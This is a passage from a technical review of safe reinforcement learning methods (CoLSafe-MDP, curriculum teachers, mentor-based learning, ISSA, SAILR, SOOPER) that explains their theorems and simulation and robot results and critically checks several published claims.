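with probability at least 1 − δ, for all S states at once, where σ is the size of the measurement noise. The first term is there because a measurement may come from a point up to R away, where the cost is different. More data do not reduce it. With the settings of Murali and colleagues (L = 0.08, R = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 5%) and 1,600 states, the formula gives 0.35 after one measurement, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08.

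That floor also weakens the guarantee on reward. The proof allows a loss of more than 2LR/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, this expression equals 16, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect a discounted total of at most 100.

On a grid of 20 by 20 cells with random costs and rewards, neither algorithm entered an unsafe state, and both reached about the same best reward. CoLSafe-MDP's computing time stayed nearly flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while SNO-MDP's rose steeply. Murali and colleagues then used a terrain model of a Martian crater region, made from orbital images. They divided it into a grid of 40 by 40 cells and set the slope limit at 29 degrees, which made one sixth of the cells unsafe.

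| Martian terrain | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with ES² |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, first stage | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, second stage | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

The last row cannot be right as it stands, because a 40 by 40 grid has 1,600 cells and only about 1,330 of them are safe. The claim that CoLSafe-MDP certifies nearly three times as many states is therefore unreliable until somebody explains the count. SNO-MDP with ES² also stops enlarging its region on purpose, so a smaller region is partly expected. The difference in computing time doesn't depend on the count and seems reliable.

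The absence of safety violations is weaker evidence than it appears. Murali and colleagues took L from the synthetic grid instead of estimating it for the crater, and the theorem covers the crater only if its slopes change that slowly. The agent in their grid world can also undo any move by stepping back, so the returnability check was redundant there. They acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP expands its region more cautiously and needs more iterations. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a rover with a slow processor, but not where extra driving must be kept to a minimum.

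### A teacher that rescues the learner

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* that safety can change abruptly. On a road, for example, a small difference in steering can separate a safe pass from a collision. In their method, the learner (the student) has no safe policy and no bound on how fast safety changes. A second program, the teacher, keeps the student safe with a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention consists of trigger states and a rule for where to put the student when it enters one. They compare the teacher to a parent who catches a child falling off a bicycle.

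The student stays safe throughout training if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no action leads directly from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one. If the rescue always works, the designer can skip the backward computation that a shield needs. For example, a car at speed 4 with five free cells ahead cannot brake in time, but an instructor with a tow cable could still stop it.

The teacher doesn't need access to the student's reward or a policy for the task. But whoever designs the interventions must know which states are unsafe and roughly what leads to them, so the method still relies on a known constraint, even though the learner isn't given it.

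Turchetta and colleagues assume that the interventions are unavailable after training, for example because they depend on motion-capture equipment that exists only in a laboratory. The student therefore trains under limits on both interventions and failures. If the two limits add up to no more than α, any policy that respects both also stays within α without the teacher.

The order of the interventions matters for learning. In the 2020 experiments on Frozen Lake, a grid world with dangerous lakes, students that the teacher always sent back to the start explored too little to reach the goal. Students that were set back only one step reached it, but their progress stalled because they had learned to recover from mistakes in a way the real task didn't allow. The best curriculum began with the mild intervention and switched to the strict one. The teacher found it by training 30 students one after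 another.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the teacher chose between two interventions that confined the craft to a narrow or a wide corridor:

| Training of the lander | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Learned curriculum | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |
| Narrow corridor only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
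| Wide corridor only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |

The figures are averages over ten students. The curriculum cut training failures by a factor of almost 800 with little loss of performance, although the interventions in this environment could not guarantee complete safety. It also worked for students with noisy sensors, who failed 2.95 times on average during training, compared with 1,651.9 times without a teacher. The final policies still failed in about one landing in ten.

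### Asking a mentor

A teacher of this kind has to be able to pull the learner out of danger, whereas the mentor in later theoretical work only answers questions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a new situation at each of T steps and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent is never reset and never observes how dangerous an action was. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

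Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as T grows. They also want the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps, because an agent that asks at every step would save the mentor little work.

To learn anything from an answer, the agent has to carry it over to other situations. Write p(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. The assumption, called local generalization, is that

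$$\big|\, p(x, m(x)) - p(x, m(x')) \,\big| \;\le\; L \cdot \text{dist}(x, x')$$

for any two situations x and x′. If the mentor brakes when a truck is 20 metres ahead, braking at 21 metres must be almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do at 21. The agent does not need to know L, unlike CoLSafe-MDP, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

Even this is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1, so catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. They represent each situation as a random number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the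 middle. The safe action varies independently between sections, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without an answer and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore acts wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−11), or less than one in 50,000.

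The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. A common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "brake if the gap is below some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. In the construction with sections, the dimension grows without limit. (The proofs for this measure also require that situations do not concentrate too heavily on a few points.)

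### The rule for when to ask

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and uses these weights to propose an action. It then finds the past situation closest to the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If that situation is further than a threshold ε from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random times and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the mentor's answer.

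Learning limits the number of mistakes the agent makes. The agent asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, so it can make mistakes only in familiar ones. By local generalization, each of these mistakes raises the risk of catastrophe by at most Lε.

Plaut and colleagues extended the method in their 2025 paper from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a Markov decision process without resets. They compare the reward of the agent with the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, each on their own path. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1. If n numbers describe a situation, they prove that

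$$\text{regret and questions} \;\le\; \tilde{O}\!\left( T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}} \right) .$$

Both grow more slowly than T. Earlier guarantees of this kind with outside help covered only finitely many states.

The exponent follows from the settings of the algorithm. The random questions keep the number of mistakes to about T^(1/(2n+2)). With ε = T^(−2/(2n+2)), the total added risk is at most L times T^(−1/(2n+2)). Because a catastrophe can reduce the reward by up to 1 at every step, the loss is at most T times that risk. This calculation and the table below omit constants and logarithms. The table shows how T^(−1/(2n+2)) depends on n. This factor bounds the share of steps with a question, the average loss and the added risk of catastrophe.

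| Numbers that describe a situation | Factor after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 6 (a drone's position and velocity) | 37% | 10²⁸ |
| 14 (a robot arm with seven joints) | 63% | 10⁶⁰ |

The theorem holds for the drone but has no practical use, at least in the worst case, because the agent has to ask the mentor about situations throughout an n-dimensional space, and the number of these situations rises exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also point out that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

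### Whether a mentor is a safe policy on request

Plaut and colleagues present the mentor as an alternative to prior knowledge, because their agent does not need the safe policy, resets or observed safety costs that OptPess-LP and S-OPS require. The opposing view is that safety from the first episode requires a known safe policy. Stradi and colleagues cite an impossibility proof that supports this view.

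The two positions are similar because both rely on prior knowledge, which the agent holds in one case and the mentor holds in the other. At the first step the agent has no earlier answers, so it treats every situation as unfamiliar and asks the mentor. An agent that asks at every step carries out the mentor's policy exactly. Whatever safety it has at the beginning comes from that policy, just as the safety of OptPess-LP comes from the slow route. Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

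The operator of S-OPS must know that the safe policy has a margin and how large it is, while nobody has to measure a mentor's risk. But the mentor theorem only guarantees safety relative to the mentor. It includes no cost limit α, so if the mentor crashes on 5% of trips, the guarantee still holds if the agent does too. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever do better than the mentor, whereas S-OPS approaches the best safe policy even from a poor start. Plaut and colleagues mention a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent reaches the best possible reward, but only with finitely many states and hypotheses, and with a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes the best one.

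A human mentor also has to do the work of answering, whereas a stored policy can be run a million times with almost no effort. If the mentor had to answer in 37% of a million steps, they would need to give 370,000 answers.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) varies the arrangement with an agent that weighs a very broad range of hypotheses about the world and hands control back to a mentor when pursuing reward looks risky. The agent's regret against the best of several mentors grows more slowly than time. The safety theorem is again relative, in that the agent's own pursuit of reward does not bring about any given simply describable event until a mentor has done so. The paper does not give a version that a computer could run, and leaves that to future work.

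*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain from acting. The agent's prior knowledge is instead a baseline policy that already works well in familiar situations. The regret bound still depends exponentially on the dimension. Plaut proves that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to explore and its regret grows in proportion to time.

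## Simulation experiments with a known constraint

Many of the proved bounds are too large to be useful for predicting how often a robot will crash. Researchers therefore also count crashes in simulators, where they can set two agents the same task and compare one that is given the constraint in advance with one that has to discover it by violating it.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks, in 2019. A robot on a flat floor drives to a goal or pushes a box to one. It earns reward for getting closer and a bonus on arrival. Some obstacles are hazards, circles on the floor that the robot can drive through at a safety cost, and others are solid pillars. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for driving and one for turning, while the four-legged Doggo has 12 controls.

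Many researchers now use a successor called Safety Gymnasium. Its tasks assign costs to events including touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and breaking a speed limit (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). According to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the benchmark's limit on expected total cost is 25. If each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, a robot that averages 25 such steps per episode counts as safe. A second benchmark, Bullet Safety-Gym, has similar tasks, such as circling close to a boundary.

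### Learning the constraint by breaking it

Most methods tested on these benchmarks learn about the constraint only from the costs they incur. One of them, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted safety cost from the reward, and the weight rises while the measured cost is above the limit, as in OptPess-PrimalDual. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may break the limit while the weight is still adjusting.

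Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update instead. In simplified form, it chooses the change Δθ in the policy's parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta} \; g_r^{\top} \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) + g_c^{\top} \Delta\theta \le \alpha , \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \le \varepsilon .$$

Here g_r and g_c estimate how reward and safety cost change with the parameters. The first condition is a linear approximation based on past episodes, so the new policy can still exceed the limit. The second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, with H measuring how strongly each parameter affects the policy.

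*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested in Bullet Safety-Gym environments struggled to find a consistently safe policy, because training oscillated near the constraint limit. Its own method had negligible violations in all of those environments except CarReach.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results for PPO-Lagrangian on the same CarReach task. After one or two million training steps, 20.8% of test episodes exceeded the cost limit and 13.2% exceeded it more than fourfold. The limit applies to average cost, so some episodes can exceed it, and these percentages alone do not prove that the policies violated the constraint. But they would concern an operator who cares about single trips, since nearly two thirds of the episodes over the limit exceeded it more than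 fourfold. Adding signals from a vision-language model made no detectable difference.

### The implicit safe set algorithm

In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) gave the agent the constraint from the start. The designer states how far the robot must stay from every obstacle, and the algorithm, ISSA, queries a simulator to find where each action leads.

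It uses the safety index introduced earlier, φ = σ + x_minⁿ − xⁿ − k·dx/dt, where x is the distance to an obstacle and x_min the required distance. With several obstacles, the highest index counts. As before, an action passes if φ(s′) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}. For continuous control with η = 0, Zhao and colleagues prove that some action passes in every state if

$$\frac{n\,(\sigma + x_{\min}^n + k\, v_{\max})^{(n-1)/n}}{k} \;\le\; \frac{b}{v_{\max}} ,$$

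where v_max is the highest speed relative to an obstacle and b the strongest braking. For n = 1 the rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/b. A car with a top speed of 20 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s² then needs k of at least 4 seconds. Ignoring σ and x_min, it must keep a gap of 80 metres at full speed, although it could stop in 40. The designer gets a simple rule that requires no model of the car beyond its limits, and pays for it with extra distance.

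The proof covers robots moving in a plane, treats robots and obstacles as circles, and assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. It might not apply to a robot in a narrow gap between two pillars, because both pillars could be critical at once.

While the robot runs, ISSA handles each action that the learned policy proposes as follows:

1. Simulate the action. If the next state passes the test, carry out the action unchanged.
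2. Otherwise, pick several random directions in the space of actions, starting from the proposed one.
3. Move along each direction in steps that double in length, querying the simulator each time, until an action passes. Drop any direction that leaves the range of possible actions.
4. Between the last action that failed and the first that passed, halve the interval repeatedly to locate the boundary.
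5. Carry out the safe boundary action closest to the original proposal.

If no direction reaches a safe action, the program searches finer and finer grids of actions until it finds one, then looks for the boundary between that action and the proposal. The design rule guarantees that a safe action exists, so the search ends.

### Zero violations and 95% of the reward

Zhao and colleagues tested ISSA on eight Safety Gym environments, which differed in task and in the type, number and size of obstacles. They combined ISSA with PPO and compared the combination with PPO alone, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a safety layer, which corrects actions using a linear model of the cost learned from recorded data. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the published results averaged over the eight environments, with PPO alone set to 1.

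| Method | Final reward | Final safety cost per episode | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no protection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| PPO with safety layer | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| PPO with ISSA | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

With ISSA, the robot incurred no safety cost in any environment, during or after training, over five random seeds. The two constrained methods reduced the cost by only about half. But in the environment with one small hazard, PPO-Lagrangian ended with a cost 59% higher than unprotected PPO's, perhaps because the robot encountered the hazard too rarely to learn from it.

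Gu and colleagues warn that a cost limit of zero may lead to poor reward. In these experiments, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO lost little reward with a limit of zero, apparently because they exceeded it.

Zhao and colleagues summarise the effect of safety on reward by reporting that ISSA earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of the other safe-learning methods. Dividing its reward by that of each of the three methods in each environment gives 24 ratios, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The 9% therefore measures the spread of the ratios, which range from 75% to 109%, rather than the uncertainty in their mean.

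ISSA lost the most reward relative to unprotected PPO when the robot had to push a box among four hazards, where it earned 73% of PPO's reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% and CPO 76%, so avoiding hazards probably lowers reward substantially in that task whatever the method.

Some published costs for the comparison methods are identical to three decimals in different environments, which suggests copying errors. The average costs in the table for these methods are therefore approximate, but this does not affect ISSA's zero costs.

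The method was also tested by Zhao and colleagues on one task with Doggo, whose state takes 80 numbers. It had no violations and earned more reward than any other method. But each correction took 0.46 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds for Point. Both averages exceed the 0.02 seconds per decision available to a controller that updates 50 times a second.

About 98% of the computing time went into simulation. In one environment, searching in 3 directions instead of 10 cut the time by 70% but also cut the reward by 26%, because the corrected actions were further from those the policy had proposed. The directions are independent, so a computer can search them in parallel.

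### When the agent has no simulator to query

ISSA depends on a simulator that predicts the next state correctly. Two years earlier, Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, had published a version for systems without one. They fitted a Gaussian process to recorded transitions, which gives a predicted next state μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ_f(s, a). An action passes only if

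$$\phi(\mu(s,a)) + L_\phi\, \beta_f\, \sigma_f(s,a) \;<\; \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\; 0\} .$$

L_φ limits how fast the index can change between states, and β_f is large enough that the confidence interval contains the true next state with high probability. The left-hand side is therefore the worst plausible index after the action. The test is stricter in unfamiliar states because σ_f is large there.

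If the test is too strict, no action passes. To prevent this, the method covers the state space with a grid and finds, for each grid point, an action that makes the robot retreat faster or approach more slowly by at least a set amount. It records the results, fits the model to them, and computes a value of k that ensures every state has a safe action. If the grid is too coarse for the proof, the method refines it and starts again.

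For a simulated arm with two joints next to a wall, this took 2,516 samples and gave k = 2.54. Every sampled state had a safe action with this value, whereas many states had none with an arbitrary k of 0.1. The arm then moved at random for 2,000 steps without breaking the condition, but each step lasted a millisecond, so the test covered two seconds of motion.

The grid is the main obstacle to using the method on larger robots. An arm with six such joints has three times as many state variables, so a grid with the same spacing would need 2,516³ samples, or about 16 billion.

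For Safety Gym, Zhao, He and Liu replaced the Gaussian process with a deep neural approximation that has no proven error bound. The average cost over training fell to 1.0% of unprotected PPO's in a goal task and 0.06% in a pushing task. The reward was 94% of PPO's in the goal task and 88% in the pushing task.

These small numbers exclude any violations made while collecting the model's training data. That data came from the first million steps of an ordinary PPO agent with no safeguard, which was presumably free to drive through hazards. On a real robot, those violations would have happened before the safe learning began.

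### Masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

ISSA projects an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one it can find. The alternatives are masking and replacement, and a replacement need not resemble the proposed action. Suppose a car's policy proposes to accelerate when only firm braking is safe. Projection applies the gentlest braking that is sufficient. Replacement may apply full braking or a random safe braking force. Masking lets the policy choose among the safe braking forces.

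*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared all of these in 2022, using five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone. Every combination was safe, and replacement gave the best average performance despite being comparatively simple to build. Both tasks involve keeping a small system steady, and the researchers computed the safe set in advance, so the ranking may not hold for a robot that has to cross a crowded room.

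The methods also differ in how much they compute at each step. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, and projection needs a search for the nearest safe action. A replacement action can come from a stored emergency controller, such as one that brakes fully. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this kind of replacement is the only feasible option when there is too little time to work out the safe actions.

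Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. Without this penalty, a policy may keep proposing unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites control studies in which a filter's repeated corrections made a system oscillate because the policy did not account for the filter.

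### Conservative filters

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce the final reward. Their filter works like a shield for the largest possible safe set, but it also covers continuous states. As with a shield, learning still converges, and the best policy learned with the filter, when run through it, earns as much as the best safe policy. In their Safety Gymnasium experiments, agents with the filter had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without it. They also cite earlier experiments in which filtering sped up learning.

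The result requires the filter to be exactly right. In ISSA, the constant k controls how much the filter blocks. When Zhao and colleagues raised k in the goal task with four larger hazards, the reward fell because the robot started slowing down farther from each hazard. They recommend the smallest k that still leaves a safe action in every state.

Setting k too low is dangerous. With the plain distance to the obstacle as the index (k = 0), one examined unsafe state had no action that lowered the index. Corrections valid for continuous control also failed to keep the index down in a test with a robot that decides every 0.01 seconds. They let it jump far above zero, while the version for discrete steps steadily lowered it.

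### Policies that rely on the filter

The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies only while the filter is running. During training, a policy that proposes an unsafe action receives the reward of the action that replaces it. If a car's filter always brakes in time, a policy that proposes full acceleration until the car reaches the wall can earn as much as one that brakes by itself, so the reward doesn't favor learning to brake. If a sensor fault then disables the filter, a car running the first policy hits the wall.

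When the teacher was removed in Turchetta and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments, students that had trained only in the narrow corridor failed almost four times as often as students that had never had a teacher. The learned curriculum, which varied the intervention, removed most of that difference, so the harm came more from how the teacher intervened than from having a teacher.

Zhao and colleagues kept ISSA on whenever they measured its performance, so their result of zero violations is for the policy and the filter together. Penalizing the agent for triggering the filter should make the policy safer even without the filter, by training the agent to propose safe actions. An operator could check this in a simulator by switching the filter off after training and counting the violations.

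### The knowledge that a simulator supplies

In the Safety Gym experiments, ISSA tests a proposed action by running it in the same physics engine that simulates the robot, and then restores the earlier state. Its predictions are therefore exact, and a dangerous trial has no lasting effect. A real delivery vehicle cannot undo a crash, so its operator would need a separate simulator of the vehicle and the road, and any error in that simulator would affect the safety check.

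The experiments with ISSA show that the search and the safety index work when the predictions are right. They do not measure how often a robot would collide if its simulator were slightly wrong. Unlike the Gaussian process version, ISSA does not account for uncertainty in its predictions.

Exact predictions also hide the benefit of a safety margin. Suppose a car's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in its model. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and starts to brake 40 metres from a wall, as the exact stopping distance permits, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s. If it starts at 80 metres, as the linear safety index requires, it stops with more than 35 metres to spare. In a simulator where the brakes match the model, braking early only wastes time, so a designer who tunes k for reward there will remove the margin that the car needs on the road.

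## Simulation and robot experiments with a fallback policy

An agent that starts from a known safe policy doesn't need to query an exact simulator before each action. However, the proofs don't establish how long the agent must keep running that policy before it finds a better one. Bura and colleagues tested this in three small simulated environments in the paper that introduced DOPE.

### DOPE against OptPess-LP and AlwaysSafe

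The simplest environment is a ring of three states. In each of six steps the agent moves on or stays. Staying in state 1, 2 or 3 scores that number of points at a safety cost of 1, and the limit is 3. (The paper calls the points a cost to minimise, but then the agent could always move and the limit would not matter.)

In the second environment, a base station streams video to a device whose buffer holds 20 packets. In each of ten steps, the station uses either a fast service, which delivers a packet 90% of the time, or a slow one, which delivers 10% of the time. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. In the third environment, a shop orders stock for a week under a limit on purchase and storage costs.

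The known safe policy was the best policy under a limit set at 10% or 20% of the real limit α (the paper gives both figures). The margin d was therefore at least 80% of α, which is an easy case for algorithms whose regret grows as d shrinks.

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, with OptCMDP (an optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues) and with AlwaysSafe. AlwaysSafe tightens the limit by a rule of thumb and has no regret guarantee. It also needs a model whose safety-relevant part can be separated from the rest, so they ran it only on the ring. The curves are averages over 20 runs.

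| Algorithm | Exceeds the limit while learning | Shape of the regret curve |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Yes | Flattens early |
| AlwaysSafe | No | Keeps rising in a straight line |
| OptPess-LP | No | Rises in a straight line for a long time |
| DOPE | No | Rises in a straight line at first, then flattens |

Where the curve is a straight line, the agent loses the same amount of reward in every episode. DOPE's curve is straight until it stops running the known safe policy. OptPess-LP chose that policy for such long stretches that its curve did not flatten within the experiment in the stock-ordering task.

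The delay is easy to miss in the regret bound for OptPess-LP because it appears in the second term, which does not grow with K and is therefore left out of most comparisons. The leading terms for OptPess-LP and DOPE both grow with √K and differ by a factor of √S, which is only about 4.6 for the 21 states of the streaming task.

The algorithm's own test for leaving the safe policy gives an estimate of the delay. With 21 states and 10 steps per episode, OptPess-LP adds 211 confidence widths to the estimated cost of every step, or 2,110 over an episode. If the known safe policy has an expected cost of 0.5 and the limit is 5, this total must fall below 2.25 before the agent may try another policy. Each width must then be about 0.001, which takes more than 25 million episodes at δ = 5%, and the √K regret rate describes only what happens after that.

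The choice of performance measure can also hide slow learning. Bura and colleagues object that the earlier evidence for AlwaysSafe compared the expected cost of its policies with the optimum. An agent that stays 1% below the optimum forever does well on that measure, even though its regret keeps growing.

They also varied the known safe policy. Less cautious policies gave slightly lower regret. The difference was probably small because a less cautious policy earns more reward while the agent waits, but its smaller safety margin makes the agent wait longer.

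### SAILR and its backup policy

DOPE solves a linear program over all states, which is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) used a fallback policy in a way that works with ordinary deep learning. Their algorithm, SAILR, also needs someone to mark the unsafe states, so it relies on both kinds of prior knowledge.

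Let Q(s, a) be the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a now and the fallback acts from then on. The fallback replaces the proposed action when

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\text{fallback}) > \eta ,$$

where η is a small threshold. In the data for the learner, the episode ends at that point with a penalty of −1. Any standard algorithm can learn from such data, and the penalty trains the policy to stop proposing actions that trigger the fallback. The aim is a policy that is safe without the fallback after training.

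Suppose the estimates are sound and the learner comes within ε of the best result in this modified problem. The final policy's risk then exceeds the fallback's by at most η/(1 − γ) + ε, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.001, the first term alone is 10 percentage points. The final policy also earns at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε less than the best safe policy, where P is the probability that the best safe policy would trigger the fallback. With the same γ and P = 5%, the first term is 10, out of a maximum possible total reward of 100.

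SAILR was compared with CPO and two methods that adjust a penalty on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region smaller than the circle, and its fallback policy brakes. SAILR did better than all three methods on reward and safety, both during and after training. In the second, one link of a half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, must stay within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer unsafe training episodes than the other methods, and its reward after training was comparable to CPO's.

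A cruder trigger for the half-cheetah used only the predicted height after the next action. It allowed no violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the fallback. Wagener and colleagues suspect that this trigger blocked every action in some states. A learner that reaches such a state cannot avoid the penalty, but it may still go there if it collects more than 1 in reward on the way. Triggers that used predictions several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the fallback.

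### SOOPER's rule for falling back

SAILR compares each action with the fallback and has no cost limit, so it cannot use the spare margin when the fallback's cost is far below an acceptable limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which instead compares the cost of the whole episode with a limit. Its fallback is a cautious policy for the task itself, learned beforehand from recorded data or in an imperfect simulator.

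While it learns, the agent builds a model that predicts the next state and gives an uncertainty σ(s, a) for each prediction. With this model it computes a pessimistic cost for taking action a and then following the fallback:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big( c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \lVert \sigma(s_t,a_t) \rVert \big) \Big] , \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a .$$

The weight λ sets how much each unit of uncertainty adds. At step t the agent takes the proposed action only if

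$$(\text{discounted cost so far}) + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < \alpha ,$$

and otherwise the fallback acts.

Suppose the cost limit is 15 and the car has already incurred 4. The model predicts a further cost of 6 for the proposed action followed by the fallback, and uncertainty adds 3. The total is 13 (ignoring discounting), so the car takes the action. In a less familiar place, uncertainty might add 7, and the car would switch to the fallback because the total would be 17. As the car collects data, the amount added for uncertainty shrinks, and the car can go further before it has to fall back.

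Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that this rule keeps the expected cost of every episode within α with high probability. In an environment without randomness, the bound holds because the total checked for an action already includes the cost of following the fallback policy from there on.

The rule as published does not seem to be enough when outcomes are random. For example, suppose the limit is 0.1, the model is exact, the fallback never incurs a cost, and a risky action has a 5% chance of causing an accident with a cost of 1. Until an accident happens, the cost so far is zero and one more risky action adds an expected 0.05, so the action passes every time. The expected total cost is about 0.14 after three risky actions and 0.64 after twenty.

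Like a δ-shield, the rule does not count risks that the agent took earlier and survived. A risk budget would avoid this weakness, and SAILR's rule avoids it by letting each permitted action add at most η to the fallback's risk. The average costs measured in SOOPER's trials stayed within the limit, so the problem may matter little when outcomes are nearly predictable.

### Simulated training that ends at the trigger

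SOOPER trains its new policy inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the test would fail, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from that state. If that estimate is 6, the agent learns to take a path that passes the test when it can earn 8 there, and to let the fallback take over when it can earn only 5. SAILR instead uses a fixed penalty of −1, which doesn't depend on what the fallback would earn.

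The agent also receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. A good policy may fail the test at first merely for lack of data, so the agent has to collect those data even where it expects little reward. SOOPER explores and seeks reward at the same time, whereas earlier methods often explored without regard to reward before they began the task.

This allows a bound on regret over all of training, whereas SAILR's guarantee covers only the final policy. The bound is of order Γ^(7/2)√K, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. It grows more slowly than K only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7), which requires very smooth dynamics.

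Both theorems also require a λ so large that the agent would be far too cautious for practical use. For a state of seven numbers, γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the formula gives a λ of at least 360β/σ_w, where σ_w is the size of the random noise and β is the multiplier that turns σ into a confidence interval. With σ_w = 0.1 and β = 2, λ is about 7,200, so an uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 7 to the cost of a single step. The practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, a larger λ made the agent keep to the limit more reliably but earn less reward.

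### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main experiment covers five simulated tasks, including balancing, walking and driving to a goal. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback in a version of the simulator with different physics, such as another pole length or weaker motors, and then continued training in the correct version. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two constrained methods that have no safety guarantee during training, all starting from the same fallback. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with 128 episodes per measurement.

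SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, its final reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit. It also kept to the limit in a version of the pole task where the agent saw only camera images. When the fallback came from two million recorded steps in a Safety Gym task instead of a simulator, SOOPER again earned the highest reward and remained safe.

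The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that track the car make it hard to control. The safety cost depends on the car's kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, so a gentle touch adds little. Leaving the track area also adds to the safety cost. Starting from a fallback trained in a simulator, the car ended with about twice the fallback's reward. Across five seeds, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

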